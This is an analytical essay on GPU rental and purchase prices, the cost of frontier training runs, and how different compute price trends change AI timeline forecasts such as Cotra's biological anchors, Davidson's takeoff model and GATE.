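When the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35, renters signing new contracts got 28% fewer FLOP per dollar. Companies that already owned H100s lost no computing power, and scarcity supported the chips' resale value. If the shortage kept resale values steady for a year in which they would otherwise have halved, the owner's cost would fall from $1.74 to $0.59 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis, higher rents also make it worthwhile to keep old GPUs running for longer.

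An owner who uses the chips for its own training gives up the rent someone else would have paid. In that sense its computing has become more expensive too, and it has more reason to rent the chips out. But it can still afford its planned training run, while a renter with the same budget has to make its run smaller. Renters with long contracts at the old price are in much the same position as owners.

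Someone who buys during the shortage doesn't get this benefit. If a company pays $30,000 for an H100 that is worth $15,000 a year later because the shortage has ended, owning it for that year costs $2,400 in interest, $15,000 in lost value and $3,600 in running costs. That is $2.40 an hour, slightly more than renting.

### How much of a training run's cost is the chip

Cottier and colleagues used a similar method to estimate what AI companies spend on training runs. They count the value that hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume the hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of value a year, or about 28%, so that equipment bought for $100 is worth $72 after a year. The cost of a run is then approximately:

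value at the start × (chip-hours / hours in a year) × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10. An H100 bought for $26,000 costs about $52,400 with the server and networking included. By this formula, using it costs $1.93 an hour when it is new and $1.40 an hour after one year.

The 28% comes from the rate at which new chips improve in FP32 price-performance, not from resale prices. This assumes that old chips lose value exactly as fast as new ones get cheaper per FLOP/s. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* supports such an assumption by arguing that nobody will pay much for an old chip when a new generation offers better value. But buyers will pay more for old chips in a shortage, so the method would overstate owners' costs for a year in which resale prices held steady.

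The exact rate has a modest effect on the cost estimates. When Cottier and colleagues tried 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude instead of 0.14, their estimates changed by −15% and +10% on average. Faster depreciation means that a run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but also that the hardware is worth less when the run starts.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. These shares leave out buildings, data-centre staff and interest. Epoch AI's newer data-centre model includes them. Servers, including their chips, still make up 60% of the total in that model, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Electricity is about 7%, based on the model's inputs.

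Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models with known costs. The final training run of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 1.16 million A100-hours at 150 trillion FLOP/s per GPU (48% utilisation), for a total of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. They estimated that this would cost $0.8 million on owned hardware and $2 million at cloud prices. The project's budget implies about $1.2 million, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost based on the training log is $2 million, much closer to the cloud estimate of $1.5 million than to the ownership estimate of $0.7 million. Two cases are too few to show which method is better, but they suggest that the true cost is often higher than the ownership estimate.

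### What training runs have cost

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most expensive model in Cottier and colleagues' data. Its final training run cost about $40 million in hardware value and energy, but buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. The run cost so much less because it used up only a small part of the chips' useful life, and OpenAI or its cloud provider could then use them for other work. A company that bought such a cluster for only one run would get about a twentieth as many FLOP per dollar.

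The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Cottier and colleagues expected it to reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which show roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about 2-fold growth a year. Actual growth may be faster, because the chart covers only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate.

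Much higher training cost figures usually cover more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* reports that Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, puts the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, but doesn't explain what that includes.

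## What the rates imply for affordable AI training

Suppose a training run costs *C* today, a developer can spend *B*, and the price of computation takes *T* years to fall tenfold. The run becomes affordable after:

years = *T* × log₁₀(*C* / *B*)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold price falls the developer must wait for. A $1 billion run needs two to reach $10 million. That takes 34 years at the rate from AI Impacts' active prices (17 years per tenfold fall) and 25 years at the rate from its release prices (12.5 years). It takes about 16 years at the rate across Epoch AI's 470 GPUs (8.2 years) and under 12 years at the rate for chips bought from 2023 to 2025 (5.8 years).

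### When the budget grows too

Few developers will keep the same budget for decades. If the budget grows by a share *b* each year, the cost of the run and the budget move towards each other:

years = log₁₀(*C* / *B*) / (1/*T* + log₁₀(1 + *b*))

The table shows how many years a developer who starts with $10 million waits for the $1 billion run.

| Tenfold time of the price | Budget stays the same | Budget grows 20% a year | Budget doubles every year |
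|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 34.0 | 14.5 | 5.6 |
| 12.5 years | 25.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| 8.2 years | 16.4 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| 5.8 years | 11.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The choice of price series changes the estimate of when a training run becomes affordable by 22 years if the budget is fixed, but by only about 16 months if the budget doubles every year. The disagreement over GPU prices therefore matters much more to a university group with a flat grant than to a company that raises more money every year.

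### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Such a model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lays out the steps of the forecast.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain as a guide and weighted six guesses, or anchors. For three of them, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain. These three differ in how long the model must work on a task before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

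| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation in animal brains during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

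The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, or fall tenfold every 8.3 years, and level off after falling by a factor of a million.

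A rough calculation for 2050 combines the trends. Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which becomes about 4 × 10^20 by 2050. If the largest economy is then worth $50 trillion, 1% of it, $500 billion, buys 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 2.5 years over those 30 years, this is equivalent to about 8 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is enough for the medium-task anchor but not for the long-task one. Cotra's full model spreads each requirement over a wide range and gives a probability of about 47% by 2050.

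If prices after 2025 instead fall tenfold every 17 years, the computation available in 2050 is lower by a factor of about 35, and developers reach the same point roughly eight years later. That difference is small next to the spread of the anchors, which covers 13 orders of magnitude. A reader of Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* made a similar point in 2023, reporting that changing only the training requirement to a value the reader found reasonable moved the median date to about 2030.

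Later forecasts have kept this structure but no longer base the training requirement on the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also multiplies investment by price-performance, but it takes the requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between computation and a model's performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Model originally set the requirement using the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

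### How Cotra's price forecast held up

Cotra's starting level was a bigger problem than the yearly rate, which was good. The rate is close to the 8 to 9 years that most studies of FP32 release prices find, and somewhat slower than the estimates of about 7 years for FP16.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the 2020 figure nearly tenfold. The new A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 used in the original estimate. The estimate also used a rental price of about $1 an hour for a V100, while big companies paid two to three times less. And it assumed utilisation of one third, which had since improved to about half. Together:

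2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

Cotra did not change the rate at which prices fall. At that rate, a correction of this size equals about eight years of falling prices. More than three of those years come from using the price a renter pays to answer a question about the largest companies.

The original forecast was based on rental prices and predicted them reasonably well. The next table uses Cotra's utilisation figure of one-third and H100 rental prices from October 2025 to November 2026.

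| Date and hourly rent | FLOP per dollar | Cotra's 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, $1.70 | 7.0 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| March 2026, $2.35 | 5.1 × 10^17 | 5.6 × 10^17 |
| Late November 2026, $2.95 | 4.0 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^17 |

Anyone who checked in October 2025 would have called the forecast too pessimistic, and anyone who checked a year later would have called it too optimistic. (The November rent is a short-term price and the other two are for one-year contracts, so part of the last gap comes from the kind of rental.)

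The revised forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A GB200 bought for $37,000 and run for four years at half its peak FP16 speed delivers about 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so the forecast was close if only the chip's price is counted. If the rest of the data centre triples the cost, as it roughly does for an H100, the figure falls to about 1.4 × 10^18.

Cotra also moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, though mostly for other reasons. The main one was that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and this is a lower threshold than automating nearly all remote work. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that January's forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

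Prices contributed little to the error in Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar were both close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least thought, and had based it mainly on one study of image classifiers.

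### Forecasters who expected slower falls

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, several questions that match Cotra's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model, which shows how a different price forecast changes the result.

The superforecasters expected 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, less than a fifth of Cotra's revised figure for 2025. Most of this gap arises because the superforecasters' question was based on a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra was estimating what big companies pay after discounts.

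Their answers also implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years, or fall tenfold every 13.6 years. Hadshar explains that, for the short run, Cotra counted gains specific to machine learning that the tournament question left out. For example, Cotra expected gains of about 2x from switching to 8-bit numbers and about 3x from chips that devote fewer resources to moving data. For the long run, Cotra put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing.

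With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date moves from 2050 to about 2090. The price trend contributes to this delay, but their spending forecasts are the largest cause. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which is less than GPT-4's final run alone cost, and their later forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years.

### Forecasts in which research drives the price

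Cotra's price trend is independent of spending on chip development. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, instead made hardware progress depend on research. In this model, more investment leads to chips that provide more compute per dollar, which allow larger training runs. The resulting AI systems attract more investment and take over some of the research.

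According to *GATE*, Davidson estimated from GPU data for 2006 to 2022 that each doubling of research input produces about 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. If the price series used had shown a tenfold fall every 17 years instead of every 8, the same research would have produced half as much progress, and the estimate would have been about 2.5.

Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) entered newer growth rates from Epoch AI, which moved the date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and the two changes together moved the date to late 2028.

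In the updated model, computation per dollar improves about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation. At a rate of tenfold every 5.8 years, the same gain would take 23 years. *GATE* cites a figure of 1.6 to 2.2 years to build a new chip factory, so even a large workforce of AI researchers would struggle to deliver such a gain in two years.

*GATE* also links hardware progress to research, and adds a ceiling. If *H* is computation per dollar and *R* is yearly research spending, then:

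growth of *H* = θ × *H*^(−0.077) × *R*^0.14 × (log *H*max − log *H*) / (log *H*max − log *H*₀)

The constant θ sets the starting growth rate at 27.5% a year, a tenfold gain every 8.4 years. Because the exponent on *R* is small, doubling research spending, which starts at $100 billion a year, raises the growth rate by only about 10%. The negative exponent on *H* makes progress harder as chips improve, so research spending has to rise about 3.5-fold for every tenfold gain to keep growth steady, even before the ceiling has any effect.

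The final fraction starts at 1 and shrinks to 0 as *H* approaches its maximum of 10^23 FLOP per dollar per year. That maximum comes from energy, since even a free chip needs electricity. An estimate of the physical limit for current chip technology is 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. If electricity falls to a tenth of its present price, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules:

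5 × 10^15 × 3.6 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP per dollar

Spreading this over a ten-year chip life gives 10^23 a year.

The starting value of 10^18 is for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, so the calculation compares two different kinds of arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, the energy limit is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^22 and the room for improvement from a factor of 10^5 to 10^4. This difference is well within the published range, which extends a factor of 100 either way.

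The ceiling has little effect at first. If research spending keeps the underlying growth at 27.5%, the first tenfold gain takes about 9 years, the second 12, the third 17 and the fourth 29. With the lower ceiling, the first tenfold gain still takes less than 10 years, but the third takes 23.

### How much of the growth comes from cheaper hardware

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Crox attributes this to spending that grows about 2.5-fold a year and hardware that becomes 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to be measured in logarithms. The table uses 4.5-fold growth, a 45% hardware gain and a threefold gain from algorithms.

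| Source of growth | Yearly multiple | Share of growth in computation | Share when algorithms count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.5 | 61% | 35% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.45 | 25% | 14% |
| Longer runs and other factors | 1.24 | 14% | 8% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | – | 42% |

Cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in computation, and about a seventh of the growth once better algorithms are included. The first share rises to 31% with Astral Codex Ten's figure of 3.6-fold growth in computation and Epoch AI's newest price-performance rate of 49%.

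A slower fall in hardware prices therefore delays the largest training runs less than one might expect. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.1 years. If hardware improved at only the 17-year rate and everything else stayed the same, it would take 3.6 years.

This holds only while spending keeps growing so fast. Crox expects the present pace to last until around 2030, because going further would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and roughly as much again to serve customers. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, a tenfold increase in computation would take 5.4 years with hardware prices falling tenfold every 5.8 years, or 14 years with prices falling tenfold every 17 years. Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s therefore depend far more on the choice of price series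 than forecasts for 2028 do.

### Who gains when computation gets cheaper

Falling costs help small and large developers at the same time. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model.

The cost of AI training depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the price per FLOP/s falls tenfold every 8.2 years, cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 3 over those four years. Better algorithms and other savings must account for the remaining factor of about 65.

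The same goes for the $1 billion run. If algorithms cut the computation it needs threefold each year, a developer with a fixed $10 million budget can match the result in 3.1 years at the 5.8-year hardware rate and 3.7 years at the 17-year rate. But the developer has to know those algorithms, and Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies may keep their advances to themselves. A developer who learned none of them would have to wait 12 to 34 years for cheaper hardware. A company can remove the wait by publishing its trained model.

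By the time a small developer catches up with the leader's old model, the leader will have a newer one. If a company spends 100 times as much as its rival and both get the same price cuts and algorithms, it still trains with 100 times as much computation. If it also doubles its budget every year while the rival's stays flat, the gap grows to 800 times in three years.

A large gap in computation matters less for tasks where performance has a natural limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computation can barely improve them. For tasks without such a limit, Pilz and colleagues expect new capabilities, including dangerous ones, to appear first at the companies that spend most and to spread later. They want governments to use that delay to prepare defences, for example by having the leading models find software vulnerabilities before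 weaker models can exploit them.

### Which price to put into the formula

For a large laboratory, the right starting point is the negotiated purchase price of new chips, plus the cost of servers, networking, buildings and power. Epoch AI's average over chips bought comes closest to this.

For a small developer that rents GPUs, the relevant prices are rents, preferably for the contract length it can afford. An H100 renter in March 2026 got about a third as many FLOP per dollar as the chip's purchase price alone would suggest. A forecast based on the purchase price would therefore put the date when this developer can afford a given training run four years too early if the price of compute takes 8.2 years to fall tenfold, and more than eight years too early if it takes 17. Active shop prices suit hobbyists and small research groups that buy a few cards.

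Forecasts of how widely an AI capability will spread need both purchase and rental prices for GPUs. When the leading developer reaches the capability depends on purchase prices, while how soon others follow depends on rental prices. The two diverged in 2026, and small developers without long contracts fell further behind for a time, even though the technology was improving.

### Reasons the trend might not last

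Physical limits are the most familiar objection, and several of the tournament's teams raised it. Even with the 16-bit correction, the energy limit in *GATE* leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, so it is a poor reason to expect a slowdown before 2035. *GATE* acknowledges that engineers may run into other limits sooner.

The cost of chip factories is a more immediate concern. In response to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a reader objects that each generation of factories costs more than the last, and that the industry can't take up an ever larger share of the economy. The reader calculates that if better factories had driven all the progress, keeping that share stable would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 years to about twenty, or a tenfold gain every 66 years.

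But better factories drove only part of the progress, and only a small part in Dally's breakdown of Huang's law. This argument weakens with time, though, because much of the rest came from one-time gains.

Memory is another cost that falls more slowly. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* wrote that the amount of ordinary computer memory per dollar has grown about 18% a year since 2010, or tenfold every 14 years. The commenter added that memory had not been the limiting factor so far. It became a limiting factor in 2026, when memory ran short.

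That shortage shows that demand can outrun supply for a year or more. *GATE* includes a penalty for growing too fast: with its default settings, adding computing power at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock costs ten times the normal price. This penalty looks much too steep, because the world's stock of AI computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year while new chips kept getting cheaper per unit of performance. A milder penalty would still be consistent with the rise in rents.

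Market power can also keep gains from reaching buyers. Nvidia's profit is about 75% of its prices, and a seller with that much market power can raise prices whenever its chips improve. But a constant profit share doesn't change the yearly rate at which prices fall. A high profit share also leaves room for competitors. If they forced prices down to cost, buyers would get a one-time fourfold price cut, equal to about five years of progress at the 8.2-year rate.

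Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, so if its price doubled, a given training run would become affordable about three months later. A lack of grid connections is more serious, because chips can't be used for training without power, whatever their price.
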